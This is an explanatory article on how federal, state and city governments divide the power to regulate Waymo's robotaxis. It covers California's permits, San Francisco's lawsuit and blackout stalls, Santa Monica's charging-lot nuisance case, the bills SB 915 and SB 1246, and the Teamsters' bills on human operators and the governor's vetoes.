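# Waymo's disputes with states and cities over who regulates robotaxis

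## Who decides whether a driverless taxi may operate

Waymo is an American driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. Passengers hail a car with an app and software drives it, while remote staff can advise a car that gets stuck. In October 2025 Waymo sold driverless rides in five cities: San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, according to a Bloomberg article in Claims Journal. A year later it operated in 15 US cities and had named 15 more as next, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. The new cities include Las Vegas, its first in Nevada, as KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas* reported in September 2026. In October 2026 Waymo opened its service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with the app, according to its *From the road* (2026).

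The investor research site Sacra put Waymo's total at more than 500,000 trips a week in early November 2026, across 14 cities (others counted 15). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 California rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, based on state filings. The two figures are for different months, but together they suggest that roughly two thirds of Waymo's trips take place under California's rules. Waymo has about 4,000 cars and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to unnamed insiders cited in KSL's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. Most of those cars will have to operate in new places, and American law gives no single office the power to approve that.

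### Federal, state and city powers

A robotaxi is an autonomous vehicle (AV) that carries paying passengers with no driver. Three levels of government have some say over it.

The federal government regulates the vehicle as a product, through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for all motor vehicles on public roads, including autonomous ones, and requires autonomous vehicle companies to report crashes. States regulate the vehicle's use. They license drivers, register cars and write most traffic law, and the same power lets them decide whether a car may drive itself. Cities regulate parking, curb space, what owners may build on their land, and nuisances such as noise. A city may well have the power to refuse a charging depot next to a row of houses, but not the cars that would charge there.

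This division developed when cars had human drivers. The federal government regulated the car, the state licensed the driver, and it was usually clear which of the two a rule concerned. In an AV the driver is part of the car, so a rule about how the car drives can look like a rule about how the manufacturer builds it.

Whether such a rule survives depends on preemption, the principle that a higher level of government's law displaces a lower level's law on the same matter. Federal motor vehicle safety law generally preempts state vehicle safety standards that are inconsistent with federal ones. The issue arose in California's legislature in 2026 with SB 1246, a bill on how companies deal with crashed and stuck AVs, which the governor signed on 30 September. An early version would have required the state's highway patrol to approve the design of a system for manually overriding a stuck car.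 In the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), staff warned that federal law might preempt parts of the bill, and that such design requirements were more the federal government's responsibility than the highway patrol's.

States can preempt cities in the same way, and with fewer limits, because a city's powers come from the state. Since 2017, Texas law has barred cities from regulating how AVs operate. The effect is similar in California, but there it comes from state agencies issuing the permits.

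Congress could settle much of this question but so far has not. It came closest in 2017, when the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states and cities from setting their own rules on the design, construction and performance of autonomous vehicles (AVs). The Senate never voted on it, and members of Congress have reintroduced versions since. In the autumn of 2026, California was still using its own power over AVs, enlarging the area where Waymo may operate and enacting new AV law.

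Two federal efforts from July 2026 could change how authority over robotaxis is divided between the federal government and the states. Representative Kevin Mullin, a Democrat whose district lies just south of San Francisco, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. Its supporters want nationwide standards that keep AVs from impeding emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Whether those standards would override stricter local ones depends on what Congress writes about preemption. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is also developing safety requirements for how AVs behave on the road, which has been the states' responsibility. If NHTSA adopts such requirements as federal safety standards, companies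 will be able to argue, as they cannot today, that federal law preempts state rules on the same behavior.

### California's two permits

A company that wants to run robotaxis in California needs permission from two state agencies, in a fixed order.

Companies first need permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In 2012 the legislature passed SB 1298, which allowed companies to test AVs on public roads with a driver aboard. The DMV issued rules for such testing in 2014, and in April 2018 it finished rules for testing and deploying AVs without a driver. A company now typically gets three permits in turn: one for testing with a driver, one for testing without a driver, and one for deployment, which means ordinary use by the public. As of June 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation, 36 companies held a permit to test with a driver, six had received one to test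 without a driver, and three had received one to deploy without a driver. One of those three, General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, later lost its permits to run without a driver.

The statute limits the DMV's discretion. According to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), the department must approve an application if it finds that the company has submitted the required information, tested its vehicles enough to show that they are safe on public roads, and complied with the regulations. The criteria do not include lost taxi jobs or a mayor's objection.

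The DMV has more discretion after it approves a company. Under the 2018 rules its only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit, a drastic response to repeatedly blocked intersections. Since 28 April 2026 it has also been able to cut the number of cars in a given area, shorten their hours, or shrink their operational design domain, which is the places, road types and weather in which they may drive. California law also already lets the DMV require a test driver or support person in the vehicle under certain conditions, as a penalty for a company with problems.

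A company with a DMV permit still needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to sell rides. The CPUC has broad power to supervise every "charter-party carrier of passengers," which state law defines, roughly, as anyone who transports people by motor vehicle for pay on a public highway. The category is older than AVs and covers limousines and chartered cars, but robotaxi companies also fit the definition. The governor appoints the CPUC's five commissioners.

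The CPUC's review is fairly narrow. *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, an August 2023 note from the law firm DWT, describes the test the commission applied that month when it voted 3-1 to let both companies charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Each company had to comply with the general order for charter-party carriers, which includes basic safety and insurance requirements, and submit a Passenger Safety Plan with adequate policies for minimizing risk to passengers. Neither requirement covers incidents such as a car blocking a fire engine. The commissioners discussed such incidents before they voted, but the DMV is mainly responsible for the safety of everyone outside the vehicle, and it had already given its approval.

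A carrier with this authority must send the CPUC quarterly reports on its service, including miles driven, wheelchair-accessible rides and service to disadvantaged communities. The commission can investigate the carrier and can change, suspend or revoke its authority. In July 2026, only Waymo had authority to operate commercially in the CPUC's driverless program. The following month, the commission approved an expansion that covers 18 counties, including Sacramento and San Diego. Hubbard found that Waymo's third-quarter filings covered 6,298 census tracts, up from 1,796 in five counties. Hubbard reads this as a statement of intent, since ride locations are hidden in the filings. Even so, the commission opened all of that territory with a single decision on which no city there had a vote.

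### Where a city comments and where it decides

Cities take part in these proceedings by writing letters, much as companies and unions do. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, a local agency, asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city. It cited 911 calls about AVs that had stopped in traffic for anywhere from a few minutes to hours. The CPUC had to consider the objection but could overrule it, and did so in August. A city that loses at this stage can ask the same commissioners for a rehearing.

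Local officials have somewhat more power once the cars are running. Police cannot ticket a driver when the car has none, so a 2024 law, AB 1777, lets an officer issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the manufacturer for breaking state traffic law or a local traffic ordinance. The city can thus record a violation, and the notice can lead the DMV to act, but the state decides the consequence. City attorneys have a stronger power in principle, because they may prosecute a charter-party carrier for violations of law connected with carrying passengers. A carrier that breaks the CPUC's rules commits a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, up to three months in jail, or both. The fine is not much of a deterrent to Waymo, which raised $16 billion in a single round in February 2026.

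The city keeps its ordinary authority over land and curbs, and its rights as a property owner, but these don't let it decide whether robotaxis may use the public streets. Many large American airports belong to cities, and an airport can set terms for the companies that pick up passengers there. When Waymo began serving San Antonio's airport, the official it quoted in its announcement was the city's director of airports.

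Advocates of local control want cities and counties to have the power to permit, limit or set conditions on robotaxis within their borders, and they cite taxis as the obvious precedent. Cities and counties license taxis in California, and a local authority can also inspect the cars and vet the drivers. San Francisco has long limited the number of taxis through permits called medallions. Although a Waymo ride is like a taxi ride to the passenger, it is legally closer to a chartered car because the passenger books it in advance rather than hailing it on the street. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) used similar reasoning in 2013 to bring Uber and Lyft under state rules, so the state already regulated most app-based rides when robotaxis arrived.

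The taxi precedent shows that a city can run a permit system for cars that carry the public, and that California has been willing to allow it. The precedent applies less well to a service area that covers 18 counties and many cities. Under a taxi-style system, any of those cities could close its streets to a car that was only passing through, unless the law exempted through trips.

### Yes by default, no by default

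States differ in how strictly they oversee robotaxis. Claims Journal describes Texas and Nevada as lenient and California as strict. When Tesla began its robotaxi effort, for example, its human safety operators (trained people who can take over the driving) could sit in the passenger seat in Austin but had to sit behind the wheel in San Francisco. Claims Journal's description is accurate about oversight, but a company that wants to carry passengers is still far better off in a state with strict rules than in one that doesn't allow robotaxis at all.

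| State | Starting rule | Who has to change the law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Driverless service allowed with DMV and CPUC permits | Opponents |
| New York | Testing only, with a person at the wheel | Waymo |
| Massachusetts | Testing with a person in the vehicle, under a 2016 executive order; no statute opens the way to driverless service | Waymo |
| Minnesota | No statute written for driverless vehicles as of late 2025 | Unsettled |

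The last column matters because changing the law is hard. A California bill can fail in committee, in either house, or by the governor's veto. SB 915 of 2024, which would have required local authorization for robotaxi service, stopped in an Assembly committee. AB 2286 of the same year, which would have required a human safety operator in heavy AVs, passed the legislature, but the governor vetoed it. Waymo's cars kept running as before after each bill failed.

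In New York, the difficulty of passing a bill helps opponents of robotaxis. The law already bars paid driverless service, so taxi drivers and unions only need to prevent a vote on changing it. A testing permit from New York City does not change that. Massachusetts is much the same, although some Boston city councilors have also proposed a local requirement for a human safety operator. Minnesota is harder to classify because no statute addresses driverless cars. A company can argue that they are allowed because the law does not forbid them, and an opponent can answer that traffic law assumes a driver throughout. Both sides therefore have a reason to want a state bill or, in Minneapolis, an ordinance.

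A defeated bill is therefore poor evidence of what the public or even most legislators think about robotaxis, since the outcome depends largely on the rule already in place. The disputes are over whether the state or the city decides, whether a person must be aboard, and, in places such as New York, whether service may start at all.

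## Should cities have a say? San Francisco, Santa Monica and the California bills

Of California's cities, San Francisco has had the most AVs on its streets and has pressed hardest for local control. In 2024 Dave Cortese, a Democratic state senator from San Jose, introduced SB 915, a bill to give cities that control. Most of the arguments on both sides date from the debate over the bill, and *SB 915 (Cortese)* (2024), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Transportation, collects them.

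Cortese argued that local governments know their streets best, pass ordinances every week and answer to the people who live there. The League of California Cities complained that cities have to deal with the problems robotaxis cause. When a driverless car stops in front of a fire engine, the city's firefighters have to get it out of the way, although the city had no part in allowing it on the street. Cities already license taxis, and SB 915 copied much of the statute that lets them do so.

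The AV industry's trade association and the state Chamber of Commerce replied that a company with both state permits could still be shut out of a city whose ordinance was onerous or inconsistent with its neighbors'. This is a problem in Los Angeles County, where a short ride can cross several cities. Among local governments, Los Angeles, Oakland and San Francisco supported the bill, while Norwalk, Danville and an association of smaller cities opposed it. Waymo also opposed it.

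The committee's staff thought taxi rules were a poor model. Cities cap taxi fares because a passenger at the curb can't compare prices, but an app shows the price in advance. Cities limit working hours to keep tired drivers off the road, but a robotaxi has no driver. The state already requires $5 million of insurance and regular inspections. The staff were less convincing on limiting the number of cars. Uber and Lyft grew without any such limit, and by a 2018 estimate they accounted for 25% of congestion across San Francisco and 36% of congestion downtown. The staff preferred congestion charges and shared rides, which may well be better tools, but the congestion is still a local problem.

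The two sides were closer on the quality of state oversight than they sounded. The staff conceded "legitimate concerns" about both agencies. The DMV took 24 days to suspend Cruise's permit after a Cruise car drove over a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and it did so only after learning that Cruise had not shown it the whole video. It also did not require companies with deployment permits to report stalled cars, so San Francisco learned of many stalls from 911 calls and social media. The staff concluded that the legislature should fix state regulation rather than hand the job to cities.

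### San Francisco's lawsuit

On 10 August 2023, the CPUC voted 3-1 for a decision that put no limit on the number of Waymo and Cruise cars. Six days later, San Francisco asked the commission to pause it. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *San Francisco seeks reprieve from CPUC decision allowing unfettered autonomous vehicle expansion* (2023), the city argued that the commission should have tied approval to the cars' performance and studied the environmental effects of several thousand more of them. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, doubted that the companies still had any incentive to solve their problems.

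DWT pointed out a weakness in the city's motion. Both companies could already offer driverless rides in San Francisco around the clock, and the vote mainly added the right to charge for them. The city therefore had to explain why fares would put more cars on the street. It could point to both companies' announced plans to expand sharply after the vote, and a company that earns money on each ride has more reason to add cars.

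San Francisco went to court on 11 December 2023, according to The Robot Report, a trade news site. At a hearing in November 2024, the city's lawyers told the judges that "there are no guardrails" on Waymo (Atkins, 2024, *SF Urges Calif. Panel To Rethink Waymo City Approval*). The Court of Appeal ruled for the commission on 14 January 2025.

The law firm Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* explains the court's reasoning. San Francisco mainly complained that the commission had considered only the safety of passengers, not of others on the road. The court answered that the commission had decided in 2020 to leave road safety to the DMV, which knew far more about it, and that nobody had challenged that decision at the time. The judges also accepted the commission's finding that Waymo had a good safety record, with few and fairly minor incidents. They rejected the city's figure for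 AV crashes, which Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025) describes as an extrapolation from limited data.

The court could reverse the commission only if no reasonable person could have reached its conclusion. San Francisco's loss is therefore weak evidence about whether the approval was wise. It does show that a city has to object when the state writes its general rules, because the state has already made the important choices by the time a company applies under them.

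The city has since asked the state for less. In February 2026 its transportation agency filed *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) with the CPUC, also on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. The agency asked the state to make AV companies write emergency plans, consult cities on them and disclose where and for how long their cars stall. It did not ask for a city permit or a limit on the fleet. The current mayor, Daniel Lurie, has intervened with Waymo directly when its cars were stuck.

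The Board of Supervisors has gone further, at least in its formal positions. It supported SB 915, and its official AV policy, a December 2022 resolution cited in the SFCTA's *AV Permitting Framework Report* (2025), lists local authority as one of its principles. Supervisor Jackie Fielder spoke out at a press conference in late 2025 after a Waymo killed KitKat, a well-known cat at a Mission District shop, according to OccupySF's *'Stuck and Confused' Waymo Robotaxis Snarl San Francisco Traffic During Massive Blackout*.

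### Blocked fire crews and stalled cars

The most quoted number in these disputes comes from the San Francisco Fire Department, which reported at least 85 incidents between January 2023 and February 2024, about six a month, in which AVs hampered firefighters or interfered with an emergency response. The department receives an average of 507 calls a day, according to the city's 2026 filing, so this would be roughly one incident for every 2,500 calls. The estimate is rough because the call average is more recent than the incidents and crews may not report every obstruction.

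The count also combines companies, and Cruise was still running driverless cars in San Francisco for much of 2023. It can't show whether Waymo's cars have become better or worse per mile, or whether they block fire engines more often than human drivers do. That comparison would require a similar log of fire engines blocked by human drivers. The count does show that the problem recurred and took up firefighters' time.

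On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power in San Francisco. Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stalls of more than two minutes among them. In 96% of these stalls, the car eventually drove on. The city inferred that up to 64 stalls ended with someone retrieving the car. Some later accounts overstate how many cars stalled. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, gives a figure of about 1,500, which confuses the number of stalls with the number of cars.

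Using 311 and 911 calls and reports from fire officials and transit operators, San Francisco made its own count of 42 separate incidents involving AVs between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymos blocking public transit, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. According to the city's records, first responders moved the cars themselves in at least four incidents. Conklin (2026), writing for the League of California Cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, puts the number of those incidents at two.

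The fire department's dispatch records identify three cases:

- The first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it so that other units could get in.
- A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo blocked a unit on its way to a working fire near Grant Avenue, after the city had told AV companies to avoid the area. Ten minutes after calling Waymo about the car, the dispatcher was still on hold.

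Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that afternoon and evening. They spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold, including 53 minutes on one call.

The city is cautious about attributing the jump from six incidents to 42 entirely to AVs, because the outage itself snarled traffic and raised 911 calls by about 40%. The tally also leaves out human-driven cars. But the city believes it missed many incidents because its staff were busy with the emergency, and it can't see how long each stall lasted or where it happened because Waymo claims that information is confidential.

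I think the hotline is the city's strongest evidence, because it needs no comparison with human drivers.

A firefighter can tell a human driver to move, but a car without a driver moves only when the company answers, and on 20 December Waymo often didn't answer. A similar failure occurred on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the same hotline, lasting 38 minutes in all, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. A larger fleet can make this worse, because one fault can stop hundreds of robotaxis at once and send all the calls to that hotline.

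### From local permits to local lawsuits

Cortese's original SB 915 would have required local authorization for robotaxi service. By the time the Senate passed it, 26-9, he had narrowed it to cities of at least 250,000 people. Those cities could have set maximum fares, limited the number of cars and their hours, and fined companies for traffic violations, but could not have banned AVs that operated safely. A smaller city such as Santa Monica could have adopted rules only if a larger city on its border, in this case Los Angeles, already had, and the two sets of rules would have had to be substantially consistent.

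In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Transportation removed the local powers from the bill. Its staff had warned, among other things, that uncapped fines would tempt cities to ticket robotaxis for revenue. Cortese then withdrew the bill (Wessling 2024, *Autonomous vehicle legislation withdrawn from California senate*). He told *Government Technology* that he would bring local control back the next year.

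The legislature did pass AB 1777 that year, and its main provisions, including the notices of AV noncompliance, took effect in July 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), a manufacturer must send any notice it receives to the DMV within 72 hours, unless the DMV sets a different deadline. The statute attaches no fine to a notice, although a human driver who runs a red light can expect one. A notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it. It may or may not lead the DMV to restrict Waymo's permit.

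Other parts of AB 1777 may matter more to fire crews. A company must answer its emergency line within 30 seconds and direct its cars away from an emergency within two minutes of an official's message. The DMV may not renew a company's permit or approve a larger operating area unless the company certifies that it complies. These rules were not in force during the power cut, when one call lasted more than 50 minutes.

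AB 3061, also from 2024, sought to address the shortage of data by requiring manufacturers to report collisions, traffic violations and disengagements (cases where the self-driving system stops driving) to the DMV from July 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that he supported its intent but that the DMV could not meet the timetable. The DMV's April 2026 rules have since partly eased the shortage by requiring companies to report crashes and immobilized cars under deployment permits as well as testing permits.

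Cortese's next major attempt, SB 1246, left out local permits. SEIU California, a service workers' union, sponsored it, and the power cut became the main evidence for it. The final votes were 65-11 in the Assembly and 28-7 in the Senate. From July 2028, the signed version will require a manufacturer to send a local incident technician, who can move or tow the car, as soon as it learns that an AV is stuck and creating a hazard, or when an emergency official asks for one. If a fault affects much of a fleet, the company must immediately tell local authorities where the affected cars are.

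City attorneys and county counsels will be able to sue over two kinds of failure, and their city or county will keep any penalties. A court may impose up to $5,000 for each violation of the dispatch and notification duties, and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician.

Suppose another blackout leaves 20 robotaxis obstructing emergency crews, and all 20 are still there 31 minutes after officials ask for technicians. A court could impose at most $200,000 for the obstructions, or $10,000 per vehicle. It could impose less, or nothing, after weighing the harm, any history of violations and circumstances beyond the company's control. Claims for failing to dispatch technicians would be separate, at up to $5,000 each.

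The law also limits the penalty by starting the 30 minutes when an official requests a technician, so a company could argue that a dispatcher still on hold has not yet made a request. Cortese's office cites an AV stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City in August 2025. A highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to reach and move it, so even that case might have fallen just short of the threshold.

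The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) and later analyses show that earlier drafts were much stricter. In the table, a remote assistant advises a car from elsewhere, while a remote driver steers or brakes it.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | As signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote staff | One for every three cars, later one for every five | No ratio |
| Technician's arrival | Within 10 minutes, later within 20 minutes in 90% of cases | Immediate dispatch, with DMV guidelines on arrival times |
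| Ordinary obstructions | Removal within 5 minutes, or 30 if the car needs a technician or tow | No fixed limit |
| Location and license | US location and California license for remote assistants and remote drivers | US location and a license valid in California, for remote drivers only |
| Manual controls | An emergency steering wheel | For cars without manual controls, remote staff must be able to put the car in neutral, move it or turn it off |
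| State permits | Three violations as grounds for suspension or a smaller fleet | No such provision |

The staffing ratio would have changed Waymo's business most. In June 2026 the Assembly Committee on Transportation said Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Requiring one for every five cars would have meant 600 assistants when the whole fleet was on the road. The license rule would also have hurt Waymo, because some of its remote staff work in the Philippines. Committee staff objected that remote assistants don't drive, and that no company can guarantee an arrival time in Los Angeles traffic.

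Legislators also dropped a provision that would have let cities sue when a company violated its state permits. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance had called the bill's expansion of local enforcement significant and perhaps unprecedented for AVs that carry only goods.

That committee's July 2026 analysis lists Tesla, Zoox and the industry's trade association as registered opponents of the bill, but not Waymo. Waymo had opposed SB 915 under its own name, though its absence from this list doesn't amount to support. It had less to fear than Zoox from the rules on manual controls, since its cars have steering wheels, and it could leave the rest of the argument to the trade association. The association warned of a patchwork of local enforcement and wanted the legislature to wait to see how AB 1777 worked. The patchwork objection is weaker against SB 1246 than it was against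 SB 915, because a city can now sue only over duties that are the same across the state.

### Santa Monica's charging lots

Santa Monica has used a power it already had. In November 2024 Waymo began charging cars at two Broadway lots run by Voltera Power. Neighbors complained of reversing beeps, humming, flashing lights and workers' voices at night. Some compared it to living next to a spaceship, according to ABC7's *City of Santa Monica asking judge to declare 2 Waymo recharging stations* (2026).

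In November 2025 the city council voted 6-0 to declare the lots a public nuisance and order them to close at night. Waymo kept the lots open and sued the city on 17 December, arguing that its operations were lawful, and a week later the city filed its own case, asking a court to declare the lots a nuisance (Hall, *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute*, 2026). Waymo said it had already paid for noise barriers and software changes (Fox 11 Los Angeles, *Santa Monica residents, citizens group join legal fight against Waymo 'nuisance'*, 2026).

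On 27 July 2026 Judge Bradley Phillips issued a preliminary injunction that barred Waymo from operating the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until trial. He found that the city would probably win, that the measures taken so far had not ended the nuisance, and that the harm to residents outweighed the harm to Waymo, which could still offer rides at night in cars charged during the day.

The order was in force for less than three weeks. By 14 August the Court of Appeal had paused it, before hearing from the city, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction* (2026). In September, after reading both sides' arguments, the court extended the pause until it decides Waymo's appeal, so Waymo can run the lots all night in the meantime. The court has only suspended the injunction, although some coverage described it as overturned, and the judge's findings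 stand for now.

Even if Santa Monica won completely, the ruling would only close two lots for seven hours a night. The city says the case has never been about whether AVs belong there.

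## Should the law require a person in the vehicle? The Teamsters' bills and the vetoes

SB 1246 will make companies send a technician to a stuck car. The Teamsters, a union whose members include many truck and delivery drivers, have since 2023 backed bills in several states that would require some or all AVs to carry a human safety operator.

The Teamsters argue that when the software fails, a person aboard can take the wheel or make way for an ambulance without waiting for anyone to answer a phone. Abby O'Brien, a paramedic and union member, said in a Teamsters press release that people could die if robotaxis freeze or don't yield while she is taking patients to Boston hospitals. San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 supports the union's argument, because operators aboard could have moved most of the stalled Waymos while the city's dispatchers were still on hold.

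The union's other argument is that removing drivers saves the company their wages but costs them their livelihoods. Drivers also spend their pay where they live, while the money from a Waymo ride goes "back to Silicon Valley," as Minneapolis council member Jamal Osman put it in MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). Competition could pass some of the saving on to riders as lower fares, but that wouldn't help the drivers.

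Waymo and its allies reply that requiring an operator defeats the purpose of a driverless service. The company would have to pay the operator, as a taxi company pays a driver, and also pay for sensors, computers and remote staff, so a robotaxi would probably cost more to run than an ordinary taxi. With its June 2026 fleet, Waymo would have needed up to 3,000 operators on duty, in addition to its roughly 70 remote assistants. Waymo called the Minneapolis proposal "a de facto ban," which is close to right economically. Companies do use operators while testing in a new city, but the aim of that testing is to run the cars without them.

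The industry also disputes the safety argument. Its trade association points out that AVs don't drive drunk, text or fall asleep. A person who watches a car drive itself for hours may text or fall asleep. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator aboard was looking at a phone. An operator is much more useful for moving a car that has already stopped, because otherwise the car has to wait for a technician. The Teamsters' case is therefore strongest where a few minutes matter, as they do for O'Brien's patients.

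### Two California bills about heavy vehicles

Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, a Democrat, wrote both California bills that Governor Newsom vetoed, AB 316 in 2023 and AB 2286 in 2024. They would have required a trained human safety operator in any autonomous vehicle weighing 10,001 pounds or more. A Waymo taxi weighs far less, so neither bill would have required an operator in one.

Waymo had driverless trucks of its own, and The Verge's *California governor vetoes a bill requiring humans in autonomous big rigs* includes a photograph of two of them. But in July 2023, two months before the first veto, Waymo announced that it was postponing most of its trucking work to concentrate on taxis, and it has since grown through taxis. Its direct stake in the bills was therefore small by the time Newsom decided on them. The precedent probably mattered more, because a legislature that had required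 operators in trucks could later lower the weight limit to cover taxis.

In 2023, California did not allow heavy AVs, with or without a person aboard. The DMV had held a workshop that January on whether to lift its ban, and industry sources told Abhirup Roy of Reuters that the department's work had prompted AB 316. The bill would have limited rules that the DMV had not yet written. It would have required an operator in the trucks for at least five years and made the DMV report to the legislature on safety and jobs.

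AB 316 passed the Assembly 69-4 and the Senate 36-2, but Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2023. According to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*, his main reason was that the 2012 law already gave the DMV the power to regulate these vehicles. He wrote that the DMV consulted the highway patrol and federal safety officials and could suspend a permit if the public was in danger. He also told the state's labor agency to recommend ways to limit the harm to jobs.

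Aguiar-Curry tried again with AB 2286, a nearly identical bill. The Teamsters (2024) reported a final vote of 31-3 in the Assembly, but the Assembly has 80 members, so this was probably the Senate's vote. One day after the bill passed, the DMV published draft rules that would allow driverless trucks on California's roads. In *Gavin Newsom Uber Alles* (2024), the Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, accused the governor of welcoming 80,000-pound driverless trucks "with open arms."

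Newsom vetoed AB 2286 on 27 September 2024. His veto message, which the state's air board, CARB, reproduces in full, is more detailed than his first. He wrote that 35 jurisdictions had authorized testing of heavy AVs and that California was the only state that actively prohibited them. He said the draft rules were the most comprehensive in the country and would phase in driverless trucks. He rejected the idea that the state had to choose between protecting workers and leading in technology, and said the bill's backers had turned down several rounds of amendments from his office.

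The comparison with other states is weaker than it looks because the 35 places counted are those that allow testing, and a state can allow testing while still requiring a person in the cab. California could have both lifted its ban and enacted AB 2286.

### Why the majorities did not matter

Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. AB 316 had passed with more than enough, 69 and 36, but California's legislature has not overridden a veto since 1979, as Roy noted.

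Legislators risk little by voting for a union's bill when the governor may veto it, but voting to override him is a public break. For most of these legislators, Newsom was the leader of their own party, and he would decide on their other bills. He also vetoed AB 316 after the legislative session had ended for the year. Aguiar-Curry, who might have led an override effort, said she was disappointed but hoped to take up his offer of talks. The 69-4 vote shows that few members wanted to oppose the Teamsters in public, but it is much weaker evidence of how many would have opposed Newsom.

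### What the DMV did next

Newsom argued in both years that the DMV would regulate heavy AVs. The department finished its rules on 28 April 2026, 31 months after the first veto, and lifted the ban on these vehicles. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its heavy vehicles for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and then for another 500,000 miles without one before it can apply to deploy them commercially. *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, adds that at least 200,000 of the million miles must be in California. The company must also submit a "safety case," a document that gives evidence of the vehicle's safety on at least 14 topics.

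The state now requires a person in a heavy AV, but only until the company has driven 500,000 supervised miles. Ten trucks that each covered 500 miles a day would reach that total in 100 days. AB 2286 would have kept the operator aboard for years, whatever the mileage, and left the legislature to decide when to drop the rule.

Newsom's forecast about the DMV was mostly right. The final rules include the stages he described, and Covington notes that heavy AVs still generally may not carry passengers. But his 2024 message also said the draft would restrict heavy AVs to roads with speed limits of at least 50 miles per hour. By April 2025, according to the California Senate Committee on Transportation's *Autonomous vehicles* (2025), the DMV was proposing to bar them only from streets with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, with some exceptions.

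He has made the least visible progress on jobs. None of the highlights in the DMV's summary of the rules concerns employment. In August 2026 the Teamsters' California branch sued the DMV and other state agencies in Alameda County Superior Court. The Teamsters (2026) say that the DMV used a shortcut meant for rules with less than $50 million in costs or benefits in their first year, and that it estimated heavy AVs would eliminate no jobs.

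There is some basis for a low first-year estimate, since a company needs a million miles of testing before it can run a commercial driverless service. But the threshold covers costs and benefits of every kind. According to Missoula Current, the union argues in its complaint that truck companies will spend hundreds of millions of dollars to enter California's market. If much of that comes in the first year, the DMV's decision not to do a proper economic study is hard to defend. A win for the union would probably oblige the DMV to do one, but would not by itself require an operator in any truck.

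### Driverless deliveries and a new governor

After two vetoes, Aguiar-Curry introduced AB 33 in December 2024, which dropped the weight limit and applied to deliveries instead. An AV would have needed a human operator to deliver commercial goods to a home, or to a business that would use or sell them. Each violation could have cost up to $25,000. An early version exempted food for immediate consumption, according to Safety+Health's *California bill would require human operators in autonomous delivery vehicles*.

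The Senate committee's staff called the bill narrower than its predecessors, because driverless trucks could still have carried freight between depots, but also broader, because it would have banned small delivery AVs that the DMV already permitted. Waymo registered as an opponent, along with Tesla, Zoox and the National Federation of the Blind of California.

The trade association identified the bill's weak point, which was that it would have barred driverless vehicles from delivering parcels but not from carrying passengers. The Office of Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry (2025) said she wrote AB 33 in response to hundreds of driverless vehicle incidents in San Francisco, where robotaxis were the best-known driverless vehicles. It is hard to explain on safety grounds why the bill left robotaxis out. The bill makes more sense as a way to protect delivery jobs before driverless vans arrive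 in numbers. The California Federation of Labor Unions, a sponsor, argued largely in those terms, warning that companies such as Amazon were investing in driverless delivery to replace workers.

AB 33 passed the Assembly in the spring of 2025. On 9 September, at Senator Gonzalez's request, the Senate moved it to the inactive file, where bills wait without a vote (LegiScan, *CA AB33*). It was still there in June 2026. The two-year session has since ended, so the Teamsters will need a new bill and the signature of a new governor.

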